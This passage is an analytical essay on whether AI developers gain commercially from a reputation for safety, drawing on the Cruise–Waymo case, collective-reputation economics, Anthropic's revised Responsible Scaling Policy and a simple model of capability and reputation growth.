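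Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff in December. GM, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Waymo's business grew rapidly over the same period:

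| Date | Waymo's rides per week | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | About 10,000 | Cruise was still operating |
| August 2024 | About 100,000 | California had allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles in March |
| April 2025 | About 250,000 | GM had stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis four months earlier |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | Waymo raised $16 billion |

Waymo had also raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, at a valuation of more than $45 billion. The 2026 investment valued it at $126 billion. More rides brought in more money, which paid for more cars and service in more cities. This looks much like the loop that Anthropic's leaders have described.

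### Did the customers or the regulator do it?

As far as can be measured, the regulator was almost entirely responsible for removing Cruise. Only 22 days passed between the crash and the suspension, and for most of that time the public didn't know about the dragging. Passengers never had a proper chance to choose between a disgraced Cruise and a trusted Waymo, because Cruise was already off the road.

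Without the suspension, many passengers might have kept riding with Cruise. The victim was a pedestrian, and passengers had less to fear from this kind of failure than people crossing the street. Officials acted on behalf of people who had no part in buying or selling the rides. Cruise later agreed to pay about $2.1 million in total fines to the Public Utilities Commission, the federal road-safety regulator and the Justice Department, but losing its permits cost it far more.

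Customer demand has played some part in Waymo's growth. In 2025 the price-comparison company Obi found that a Waymo ride in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, against about $16 for Uber and $14 for Lyft. Many people chose Waymo anyway. Some may have been paying for a safer journey, but others probably liked the novelty or having the car to themselves.

Waymo has had failures of its own. In December 2025 it recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and federal regulators opened an investigation. Waymo announced its $16 billion investment less than two weeks later. Investors evidently didn't expect these incidents to stop its growth.

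Care also doesn't fully explain Waymo's success, since the company started earlier and had one of the world's richest companies behind it. Safety is also most of what engineers of self-driving cars are trying to build, so a more careful company may simply have a better product. An AI developer that delays a model to guard against misuse gets no such benefit. Still, Uber's experience was similar to Cruise's. Uber stopped testing self-driving cars on public roads after one killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The state's governor suspended its permission to test there, and the company gave up its self-driving unit in 2020.

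A careful company's advantage can grow for years if it survives until a reckless rival loses the right to operate. But no US agency issues a permit that every leading AI model needs and that officials can withdraw after an accident. The government did force Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, but only for 18 days and on disputed evidence of carelessness. OpenAI and Anthropic both stayed in business after the break-ins in July, so neither got the chance Waymo had to grow after a rival lost the right to operate.

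### The industries compared

| Industry | Visibility of failure | Ease of switching | Measured effect | Did the advantage grow or fade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Very high, but crashes are rare | Easy on routes with several airlines | Lost demand worth about 15% of one month's revenue, with weak statistical support | Faded, because the loss of demand was temporary |
| Restaurants | Low before grade cards, high afterwards | Very easy | Revenue up 5.7% with an A and 0.7% with a B, down 1% with a C | Unknown after 1998, but likely to fade as more restaurants earn an A |
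| Security software | Very high | Hard | 97% gross retention, while net revenue retention fell from 119% to 112% | Any advantage for rivals faded, as CrowdStrike's new sales recovered within about a year |
| Driverless cars | High for the crash, low for the dragging until officials saw the full video | Easy, but with few driverless services to choose from | Cruise lost its permits in 22 days; Waymo went from 10,000 to over 400,000 rides a week | Grew, after a regulator had removed the main rival |

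## Can a safety reputation be copied, spent or ruined by a rival's accident?

Waymo pulled ahead after regulators took its rival Cruise off the road. A careful AI developer can't count on regulators to remove its rivals, and while those rivals stay in business, its reputation can lose value in several ways. Rivals may copy the signs of care without being careful. The developer may cut its own precautions and rely for a while on the trust it has already earned. An accident at another company may make buyers distrust every AI developer.

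### Signals that a careless rival can't afford

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a signal can be informative even though everyone has a reason to fake it. Employers in his model can't see how able an applicant is, but they can see who has a degree. If able people find a degree easier to get, it may be worth the effort for them and not for anyone else, and employers can then rely on it. The same reasoning applies to developers. If a reputation for care is worth B, a signal separates careful developers from careless ones when

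cost to a careful developer ≤ B < cost to a careless one.

Suppose B is $50 million a year. A written safety policy costs $1 million to draft, whether or not the developer means to follow it, so careful and careless developers both publish one and buyers learn nothing from it. Now suppose a developer lets outside evaluators work in its offices and publish whatever they find. Hosting them costs $10 million. A careless developer also runs a 40% risk that the evaluators will expose something that loses it $200 million of business, which raises its expected cost to $90 million, so only a careful developer gains by inviting them. But if the developer can veto the report, the careless one's cost falls back to $10 million, and it will invite them too.

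By this test, most of what developers publish about safety is easy to copy. Producing policies, test reports and cautious language mainly takes good writers. Numbers that outsiders can't check are almost as easy to match. For example, Anthropic reported that safety work used about 6% of its research computing during one sample week in July 2026 (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). A rival could report 7% by counting more of its work as safety.

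Goals with deadlines are somewhat harder to fake, because a developer that isn't trying will miss more of them. In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at breaking its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It announced in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had succeeded by 6 October, though it had both set the goal and judged the result itself.

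Holding back a finished model is a stronger signal, because a careful developer loses less by it than a careless one. Both lose the same sales, but the careful one also values the lower risk of disaster. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had told investors that new models drive its revenue, so a long pause would be expensive. A short pause is easier to imitate, because a developer whose next model is late anyway can describe the delay as caution.

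### Do developers do what their policies say?

SaferAI's scores cover only written promises, so they can't be used to settle this question. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, such as xAI's missing test report for Grok 4.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* listed several more examples in May 2025. Google DeepMind had released its flagship model weeks before publishing a safety report on it, and the first version of the report contained few details. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI's safety testing had shrunk from months to days.

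Obsolete's main example was Anthropic. The company's policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Higher levels require stronger protections. In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it trained any ASL-3 model, it would define ASL-4, including tests to give early warning that a model was approaching that level. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, but its policy still lacked the detailed warning tests.

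An Anthropic spokesperson said that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy did describe the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted that Anthropic seemed to be keeping most of its commitments and that it was applying the stronger protections without being sure the model needed them.

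All three companies had published safety policies by then. A buyer who checked only that a policy existed would have missed all of these problems, as well as the extra care Anthropic took with Opus 4.

### When rivals copy the conduct too

The public benefits from imitation if rivals copy the precautions themselves. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic's "Race to the Top" is meant to work this way. Many recruits choose the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. Once a few have, he writes, those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect.

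This is Amodei's own account, and "more interested" could mean anything from a new policy document to a real change. But recruits are probably harder to fool than customers, because they talk to their prospective colleagues and some of them will later join and see the work themselves.

Copying doesn't necessarily hurt the developer that went first. Suppose its precautions cost it the equivalent of 8 units of sales a year and its reputation brings in 5, leaving it 3 units behind its rivals. If they adopt the same precautions, it loses the 5 units it earned by being different, but they now bear the cost of 8 too, so everyone is level. If its reputation had brought in 10 units, it would have started 2 units ahead, and copying would have removed that lead.

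A developer that thinks it can profit by standing out for safety has a reason to keep its methods to itself, while one that wants the whole industry to be safer, or finds that safety costs more than it earns, has a reason to share them. Amodei's request to his recruits makes more sense coming from the second kind of developer, and that doesn't fit well with the claim that safer technology makes more money.

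### What Anthropic promised in 2023

A developer that buyers already trust can also drop its precautions and profit from its reputation until they notice. Suppose the reputation brings in $300 million a year and the precautions cost $200 million, so being careful gains the developer $100 million a year. If it drops the precautions and buyers take four years to notice, it makes $1.2 billion in that time instead of $400 million. After that it earns nothing extra, but a careful developer would need another eight years to catch up. Economic theory suggests that buyers could take far longer than four years to notice weaker precautions against rare disasters.

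Critics have accused Anthropic of something like this over its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version (Anthropic, 2023) defined catastrophes as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic wrote that "we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safety level they required. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

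Anthropic's policy contains an explicit commitment to this pause, so *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* is too generous to the company in describing the pause as implicit and "promised nowhere". Anthropic used the word "implicitly" when it announced the policy, but in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, it called the commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

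The same essay says that Anthropic reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them. The emergency exception in the 2023 policy was much narrower than that. It covered cases such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic promised to consult governments before using it. The policy also said that dangerous models at other companies did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's models to be dangerous.

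The exception had widened by October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the promise not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But another clause in the policy, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

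### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company planned to do whatever its rivals did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said it could not commit to the second list on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reported.

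Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to. The copying problem makes the second promise hard to apply, because Anthropic has to judge whether its rivals' precautions are real and can't do that from their published policies.

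Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, speaking for himself rather than for Anthropic. He thinks the old policy did some good by making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, because many busy teams had to work towards the same public goal.

For the next levels, however, he saw no plausible way to protect the models from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something equivalent. He also expected a long "grey zone" in which Anthropic could show neither that its models were safe nor that they were dangerous. More than nine months after adopting ASL-3 protections, and after considerable research, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence either way about the relevant risk. He thought outsiders would probably have seen a lone pause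 in those circumstances as crying wolf.

Karnofsky acknowledged that many people had understood the old policy as a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In thezvi's view, the company owes something for this, because it broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for other developers and governments to trust it later. He gives Anthropic credit for saying so openly and in advance. Oliver Habryka, whom he quotes, thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promises.

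According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, the research organisation GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning and noted that the company had not lowered any existing protection. GovAI also warned that many developers had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now follow it in loosening them.

GovAI's point about existing protections affects whether this counts as spending a reputation. Anthropic gave up a promise about future precautions, and outsiders can't tell from that alone whether it went on to take fewer of them. The pause in releases it announced nine months later is some evidence against the worst interpretation. It is also more than thezvi expected in October, when he concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But the pause covers only general release, while the 2023 promise also covered training.

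A long pause in training would also be harder to afford now. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi, reported that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of the contracts. The company's $131 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover an interruption of some months, but the 2023 promise had no time limit.

### No sign that customers noticed

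The new policy got plenty of attention, and thezvi reports that almost all mainstream coverage described it as a retreat from Anthropic's core safety promises. Yet there is no visible sign that customers left over it, and the company's revenue kept growing very quickly that spring.

The timing makes any small reaction to the policy impossible to find. Three days after it took effect, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and consumers rushed to download it. Someone unhappy about the weaker promise on Tuesday might have supported the company by Saturday for standing up to the Pentagon.

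Most customers also had little reason to react. When Anthropic announced the original policy, it assured customers that the policy would not disrupt its products, and withdrawing the promise to pause didn't disrupt them either. If anything, the withdrawal made a long wait for a new Claude model less likely. Researchers, recruits and officials who had taken the promise seriously had the most reason to feel let down, but their disappointment doesn't appear in sales figures.

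### When buyers blame the whole industry

A developer that copies nobody and keeps every promise can still suffer for what other developers do. Buyers who can't tell companies apart judge each one partly by the industry's *collective reputation*, the trust or distrust they extend to the industry as a whole.

In the model in Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), outsiders have only patchy information about each member of a group, so they also rely on what they know of the group. If the group has a bad reputation, a member gains very little from being honest, because outsiders suspect everyone in it. More members then cheat, which keeps the group's reputation bad. Newcomers are distrusted because of what earlier members did. Even a brief period of bad conduct can leave a group stuck in this state long after the original cause has gone.

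In 2007, American regulators announced a wave of toy recalls, mostly because of lead in toys from Chinese factories. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, compared that year's Christmas toy sales with those of earlier years. Companies that made infant and preschool toys but had recalled nothing still sold about 25% less. But when a company recalled one type of toy, sales of its other types did not fall disproportionately. Parents seem to have avoided the types of toy being recalled more than the companies recalling them.

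Some of that 25% may have had other causes, since the study compares different years. But the pattern makes sense, because parents couldn't test paint for lead at home, and a maker with no recall might just not have been caught yet. A bank has much the same trouble judging an AI developer's precautions.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that even if its own models do no harm, a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warned that other developers might not adopt similar safety measures, NDTV Profit reports.

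### Why spillovers call for joint rules

Suppose there are five leading developers, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident every year, and that an accident at any one of them costs every developer $10 billion in lost business. The chance of at least one accident is 9.6% a year. A developer can halve its own risk for $150 million.

| Who takes the precaution | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected saving per developer | Cost to each developer that takes it |
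|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | – | – |
| One developer | 8.7% | $92 million | $150 million |
| All five | 4.9% | $471 million | $150 million |

No developer would profit from taking this precaution alone, although all five would be better off if everyone took it. An agreement to take it together would need someone to enforce it, because once the other four have paid, the fifth saves $150 million by dropping out and loses only about $96 million.

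US nuclear power companies faced this problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They realised that another accident, at any plant, could turn the public and the government against all of them. By the end of that year they had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from other power companies, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. The chief executives see one another's grades, and the industry's insurer takes them into account when setting premiums. The standard history of the institute is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994).

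The public does not see the grades, so the institute makes plants safer without improving any plant's reputation among customers. It relies on embarrassment among peers, on insurance, and on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. Peer pressure alone sometimes failed. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the commission found operators sleeping on duty and shut it in 1987. The owner's top executives left the following year, after the institute also condemned their management.

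AI developers would find such an institute harder to run. Most power companies had a local monopoly at the time, so they lost nothing by teaching one another. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and competition law could prevent them from agreeing to slow down. They also have no equivalent of the commission. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. Amodei has since proposed legislation that would require audits and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast developers can advance the frontier.

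A developer that had already paid for strong precautions would gain commercially from such rules, because its rivals would have to pay as well. That is a reason to check its proposals for requirements that mainly burden competitors, but not to reject joint rules, since the arithmetic above holds for all five developers.

### When a rival's accident helps

An accident at a rival company helps a careful developer because some of the rival's customers look for a new supplier, but it also hurts the developer because some of its own customers lose confidence in AI. Suppose 200 customers leave the rival. If buyers blame only the rival, 150 of the 200 might move to the careful developer. If they blame AI in general, perhaps only 50 move and 120 of the careful developer's own customers leave, so it ends up with 70 fewer customers.

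Which of these happens depends largely on whether buyers can tell the companies apart. If the accident happened because one developer left a server unprotected, buyers have no particular reason to doubt the others. But if an attacker used a trick that works on every leading model, buyers are right to doubt every developer, and the careful one may deserve only a little more trust than the rest.

Officials can also show buyers that rivals differ in safety, as California did when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet but didn't ask Waymo to cut its own. In July 2026, nobody could have clearly distinguished the two leading suppliers of AI to businesses on safety, because both had just had break-ins.

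The evidence also has to exist before the accident. Afterwards every developer will say that it couldn't have happened there, and a careless developer can say so as easily as a careful one. A developer that had let outside evaluators publish freely for years could show a worried bank their findings, which would be better evidence than a statement written after the accident.

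## Can the gains from reputation outrun the cost of safety?

A developer that has let evaluators publish freely for years has also paid for precautions throughout, while its rivals may have spent the savings on better models. Trust raises the developer's sales, but precautions lower them by slowing down its models. Whether it comes out ahead depends on which effect grows faster. The mathematical model below illustrates how the two effects combine, using invented numbers that nobody has fitted to real companies.

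### Two loops in one model

The model follows a careful developer and one rival, quarter by quarter. The careful developer's lead in capability is g, and its lead in reputation is ρ. Both start at zero, and a negative g means that it is behind. Its sales relative to the rival's are s, measured as a natural logarithm, so s is 0 when they sell the same amount, 0.69 when the careful developer sells twice as much and −0.69 when it sells half as much. Three rules connect these quantities:

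- Sales depend on both leads: s = bg + cρ.
- Each quarter, g changes by λs − τ. Higher sales pay for better models, and precautions cost some capability.
- Each quarter, ρ closes a fraction d of the distance to a ceiling, R, because trust can win only so many customers.

| Symbol | Value | What the value means |
|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | A capability lead of 0.1 brings about 22% more sales |
| c | 1 | A reputation lead of 0.1 brings about 11% more sales |
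| R | 0.5 | A full reputation brings about 65% more sales |
| λ | 0.1 | Selling twice as much as the rival adds about 0.07 to the capability lead each quarter |
| τ | 0.03 | Precautions take 0.03 off the capability lead each quarter, which cuts relative sales by about 6% |
| d | 0.5 or 0.1 | Trust gets halfway to its ceiling in one quarter, or in about six and a half |

Substituting bg + cρ for s in the second rule gives a quarterly change in capability of λbg + λcρ − τ. The first term makes any lead or deficit compound. Here λb is 0.2, so a gap grows by 20% a quarter, and capability lost in the first quarter does much more damage than the same amount lost in the tenth.

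To compare gains and losses at different dates, we can discount them all at 20% a quarter, as an accountant would discount future income. The safety cost then adds up to τ/(λb), which is 0.15. Reputation after t quarters is R[1 − (1 − d)^t], and the capability it pays for adds up to λcRd/[λb(λb + d)]. The careful developer pulls ahead if the second total is larger than the first. Multiplying both by λb gives the condition:

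λcR · d/(λb + d) > τ.

With d = 0.5 the left side is about 0.036, which is more than the safety cost of 0.03. With d = 0.1 it is only about 0.017.

| Quarters | Fast reputation: capability lead | Sales (rival = 1) | Slow reputation: capability lead | Sales (rival = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.03 | 1.21 | −0.03 | 0.99 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 1.49 | −0.13 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 1.72 | −0.31 | 0.71 |
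| 12 | 0.15 | 2.25 | −0.65 | 0.39 |

The developer whose reputation builds quickly falls behind in capability at first, but its sales stay ahead, and it regains the capability lead in the seventh quarter. The developer whose reputation builds slowly never recovers, even though buyers would eventually have trusted it just as much.

The good outcome depends on reinvestment. Suppose λ is zero, so that sales don't affect capability, but the careful developer has its full reputation from the first day. It starts with 65% more sales than its rival, and the ratio of its sales to its rival's falls by about 6% each quarter. Its lead in sales ends after cR/(bτ), or about eight quarters.

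The reason is that the benefit of reputation has a ceiling, while precautions reduce capability every quarter. A full reputation is worth λcR, or 0.05 of capability a quarter, but the developer has to build it before the deficit in capability grows too large. With these numbers, trust must close at least 30% of the remaining distance to a full reputation each quarter. Doubling R to 1 would save the slow developer, so a larger reputation can make up for slower growth in trust. But if R were below 0.3, even a full reputation would be worth less than the capability lost to precautions, and no speed of building trust would be enough.

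### When precautions cost less than they seem to

Some precautions slow capability gains every quarter, such as assigning researchers to safety who would otherwise have improved the model. Others cause a constant delay. A developer that tests every model for two months longer than its rival always sells an older model, but the gap between them grows only because the developer loses sales and has less to reinvest. If the delay makes the model it sells 0.1 less capable, the effect is the same as that of a τ of 0.02. The developer with the fast reputation can easily make up for this, while the slow one narrowly fails to.

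Precautions might also improve the product, which would bring τ close to zero or below it. At zero, any reputation is enough for the careful developer to pull ahead, and below zero the developer would pull ahead even without one.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies precautions of this kind by modeling one developer that supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. In this model, extra safety training reduces such accidents without making the AI less useful. The agencies will pay more for a safer AI, so the developer gains from the training even though its own reputation doesn't suffer when a chatbot goes wrong.

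But the developer may still invest too little, because it pays for the training before it negotiates its fees. Suppose the training would save the agencies $10 million and the two sides split the benefit equally. The developer then earns only $5 million, so it won't spend $6 million on the training, even though the two sides together would be better off if it did. Tsoy also limits the model to smaller errors, leaving out catastrophic risks, where precautions are most likely to make customers wait for a product or do without it.

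A real developer's safety cost combines the costs of different measures. Suppose that training its model to follow instructions faithfully has a τ of −0.01, and holding back dangerous models has a τ of 0.04. The total is 0.03, and with a fast reputation the company can afford both. A developer that cared only about profit would keep the training but probably stop holding back dangerous models, unless buyers could see the difference. Evidence that safety research improves products is therefore little help in judging whether the market will pay for restraint.

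The model's harshest assumption may be that a lead in capability grows by itself. Askell and colleagues pointed out that late arrivals can copy a leader's research. If the company that is behind closes 30% of the gap each quarter by copying, gaps no longer grow by themselves, because reinvestment adds only 20%. The long-run result then doesn't depend on how quickly trust builds. Even a developer whose reputation builds slowly regains the lead in capability, although this takes about four years. Without any reinvestment, its deficit settles at 0.1, which loses it fewer sales than a full reputation brings in. It would end up with about 35% more sales than its rival.

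The case for worrying about the cost of safety is strongest when a developer can keep its lead. If one developer's models begin to do most of the work of building their successors, and nobody else can copy those models, falling slightly behind early on could matter a great deal.

### When buyers differ

Reputation might also grow with sales, as in Fishman and Rob's model, where customers recommend a seller to newcomers. Suppose the ceiling rises with market share, so that a developer with twice its rival's sales has a ceiling of 0.85 instead of 0.5. This mainly helps developers that were going to succeed anyway. The largest safety cost that a developer with a fast reputation can afford rises from about 0.036 to 0.046. For one with a slow reputation, it rises only from 0.0167 to 0.0175, because that developer has hardly any sales lead in the early quarters, when extra trust would be worth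 most.

Many buyers only check whether a supplier meets a minimum standard. With these buyers, the careful developer loses its advantage once its rival meets the standard too. If it had the full advantage from the first day but kept paying a τ of 0.03 forever, the advantage would have to last more than five quarters to repay the cost. If it qualified in March and its rival qualified in September, the advantage would last only two quarters.

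Those two quarters are still worth having if the rival must take the same precautions to qualify. The careful developer's extra cost then ends when its advantage does, and by then it is 0.044 ahead in capability. Tsoy mentions a 2025 model by Jagadeesan and colleagues in which a provider can enter the market only if its AI model is safe enough compared with the others. Under that kind of standard, a careful developer could keep raising the level of safety that newcomers must meet.

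Separate regulated markets help less than one might expect. Suppose regulated buyers account for 30% of spending and respond to reputation twice as strongly as the model assumes, while everyone else ignores it. The market-wide average response, c, then falls to 0.6, and even a developer with a fast reputation can afford a safety cost of at most about 0.021. Regulated buyers would have to make up 42% of spending to cover a cost of 0.03.

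The problem would remain even if the rival couldn't sell to regulated buyers at all. A careful developer that had 20% of the market to itself and lost the other 80% would have one-fourth of its rival's sales. It would fall a further 0.14 behind in capability each quarter, even if its precautions were free. It would lose its place at the frontier, though it might stay in business for years.

Some buyers may count a developer's precautions against it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" no matter how the court cases end, Nolan reports. For a customer that wants no limits on how it uses a model, c may be negative.

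### What published models of AI races leave out

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model does not include customers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each team in the model chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team with a capability of 0.8 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.1, which scores 0.5. This produces the race to the bottom that Askell and colleagues described.

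*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds. Safe developers pay a cost and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster but risk suffering a disaster themselves. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds an early version of a reputation penalty. If a developer ignores safety, then with some probability customers find out and none of them adopt its product.

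The chance of exposure has to be high to make up for the advantage of speed. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), unsafe work moves a company 1.5 steps forward in each round and safe work moves it one step. Against a safe rival, a company earns 1.0 in a round by being safe and 2.4 by being unsafe. If we add the 2020 model's penalty to these payoffs, unsafe work earns more in that round unless the chance of exposure is above 58%. This calculation ignores the prize for winning the race and the risk of disaster, but a company that skips a precaution against rare catastrophes would seldom face close to a 58% chance of exposure within a few months.

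*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models customers much more carefully. It defines trust as checking less often, since checking is costly. Some users always adopt a developer's AI system without checking. Others check every time and stop using the system if they find that it is unsafe. Still others check at first, then check less often after several good results.

In one simulation, a developer receives 4 for each round in which a user adopts its system, safety costs 0.5 a round, and the official penalty for being unsafe is only 0.1. A safe developer therefore earns 3.5 a round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 a round from a user who never checks, but a user who checks leaves after the first round, which brings the average over ten rounds down to 0.39. On these figures, safety is more profitable if more than about 11% of users check and the rest adopt without checking.

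Whether enough users check on developers depends on how much a check costs. When the cost was low, all the developers became safe, even though the penalty was a fifth of the cost of safety. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and fell in cycles, because users stopped checking once developers were behaving well. At a cost of 1, users mostly trusted developers at first, developers took advantage of them, and users then stopped using AI altogether. Bashir and colleagues conclude from their whole analysis that safe and widely used AI requires both low-cost checks and penalties larger than the cost of safety.

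Their result reveals a weakness in the two-developer model above, which assumes that trust builds at the same speed no matter how much there already is. If trusted developers face fewer checks, buyers will be slower to notice when one stops deserving that trust. And customers can't check precautions against catastrophe for any price a normal purchasing department would pay.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) found a less favourable result when users trusted only under certain conditions. AI models played developers, regulators and users, and tended to trust and cooperate less than the players in a purely mathematical version. Incentives for good regulation worked when users trusted fully, but conditional trust could make things worse. Regulators' reputations mattered most in this study because users relied on regulators to judge developers.

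Other recent models focus on the race itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effects of impatience, harm to others, and competition for first place. Customers' trust is not among them. The paper also describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. In that model, racing can go on forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and the firms find it harder to slow down together if they can hide what their systems can do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) puts trust at the centre of a race, but the trust is between rival governments, each of which would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same.

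A 2026 review, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that existing models mostly assume the winner takes everything and neglect social influences on developers, such as users' expectations.

Experiments with people suggest that the early dip in capability could be the most dangerous time for a careful developer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants turned to unsafe development when it gave them a chance to catch up and when rivals had already turned to it. Some continued even when the risk to themselves was high. In the two-developer model, the developer with the fast reputation trails in capability for its first six quarters. If its managers react as the participants did, they will drop the precautions before the reputation can repay their cost.

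A company's voting structure can help its managers maintain safety precautions when results are poor. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can generally elect most of the directors. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't force Anthropic to abandon a precaution because of a few bad quarters, though its leaders remain free to abandon it themselves.

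### What is known about the numbers

Nobody has published an estimate of τ. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that precautions might slow its models relative to its rivals', so it considers such a loss possible, but the warning doesn't show how large a loss it expects. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic also says in the prospectus that safety work is resource-intensive and has an uncertain return, but predicts that the market will reward reliable, trustworthy systems.

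The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But τ measures only the difference between two developers. OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026 and Anthropic paused general releases of new ones in November, so the difference between the two companies may now be small or even have changed sign.

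Capability has no natural unit, so b and τ cannot be measured separately. Their product is easier to interpret, because it is the share of relative sales a developer loses to precautions each quarter, or 6% in the example. The evidence that customers follow capability is fairly strong. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from its newest models, and Dagens PS reports that many of its largest customers have no long contract and could cut their spending or leave. A larger b makes the condition harder to meet. If b were 4 instead of 2, even the developer with the fast reputation would fall behind, because it could keep up only if τ were 0.028 or less, and τ is 0.03 in the example.

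The value of R may be the most generous assumption in the model. No study has measured how much a reputation for safety adds to an AI developer's sales, let alone a reputation for taking precautions against catastrophe. Restaurants in Los Angeles with an A for hygiene earned 5.7% more, compared with the 65% assumed in the model. If R were 5.7%, the largest τ that reputation could repay would be about 0.004, which would cut relative sales by 0.8% a quarter. Banks and hospitals may care more about a supplier's reputation than diners do, because they can refuse to buy from a company that their reviewers reject. But to repay the cost of expensive precautions, a reputation for safety would still have to be worth several times as much to an AI developer as an A was to a restaurant.

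There is no good estimate of d either, though contract lengths suggest a maximum for some customers. If customers reconsider their supplier only when a one-year contract ends, about a quarter of them can respond in any quarter. With d at 0.25, the limit is about 0.028, just below the safety cost in the example. Customers who pay by usage can respond sooner, but only if they learn something new about the developer.

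The reinvestment rate, λ, is hard to estimate because so much of the money comes from investors. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month, but that it made an operating loss in the third quarter. Anthropic (2026) announced that when it completed its share sale in November, the banks running the sale bought an extra 147 million shares from it at $83 each, raising about $12 billion more before fees.

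In the model, a sum like this acts as an initial lead in capability. The developer with the slow reputation would pull ahead after all if that lead were more than 0.067. But investors fund careless developers too, so the money helps only if the careful developer raises more or spends it better. The money also has to buy capability quickly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a firm earns nothing from new capabilities until it deploys them, which happens after a lag, and longer testing makes the lag longer.

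### Does a reputation for safety attract researchers?

Reputation could also improve models through hiring rather than through customers, if good researchers prefer to work for a careful developer. In the slow case, the developer can sustain a τ of about 0.017, but its actual τ is 0.03. Better staff would make up the difference if they added 0.014 to its capability lead each quarter.

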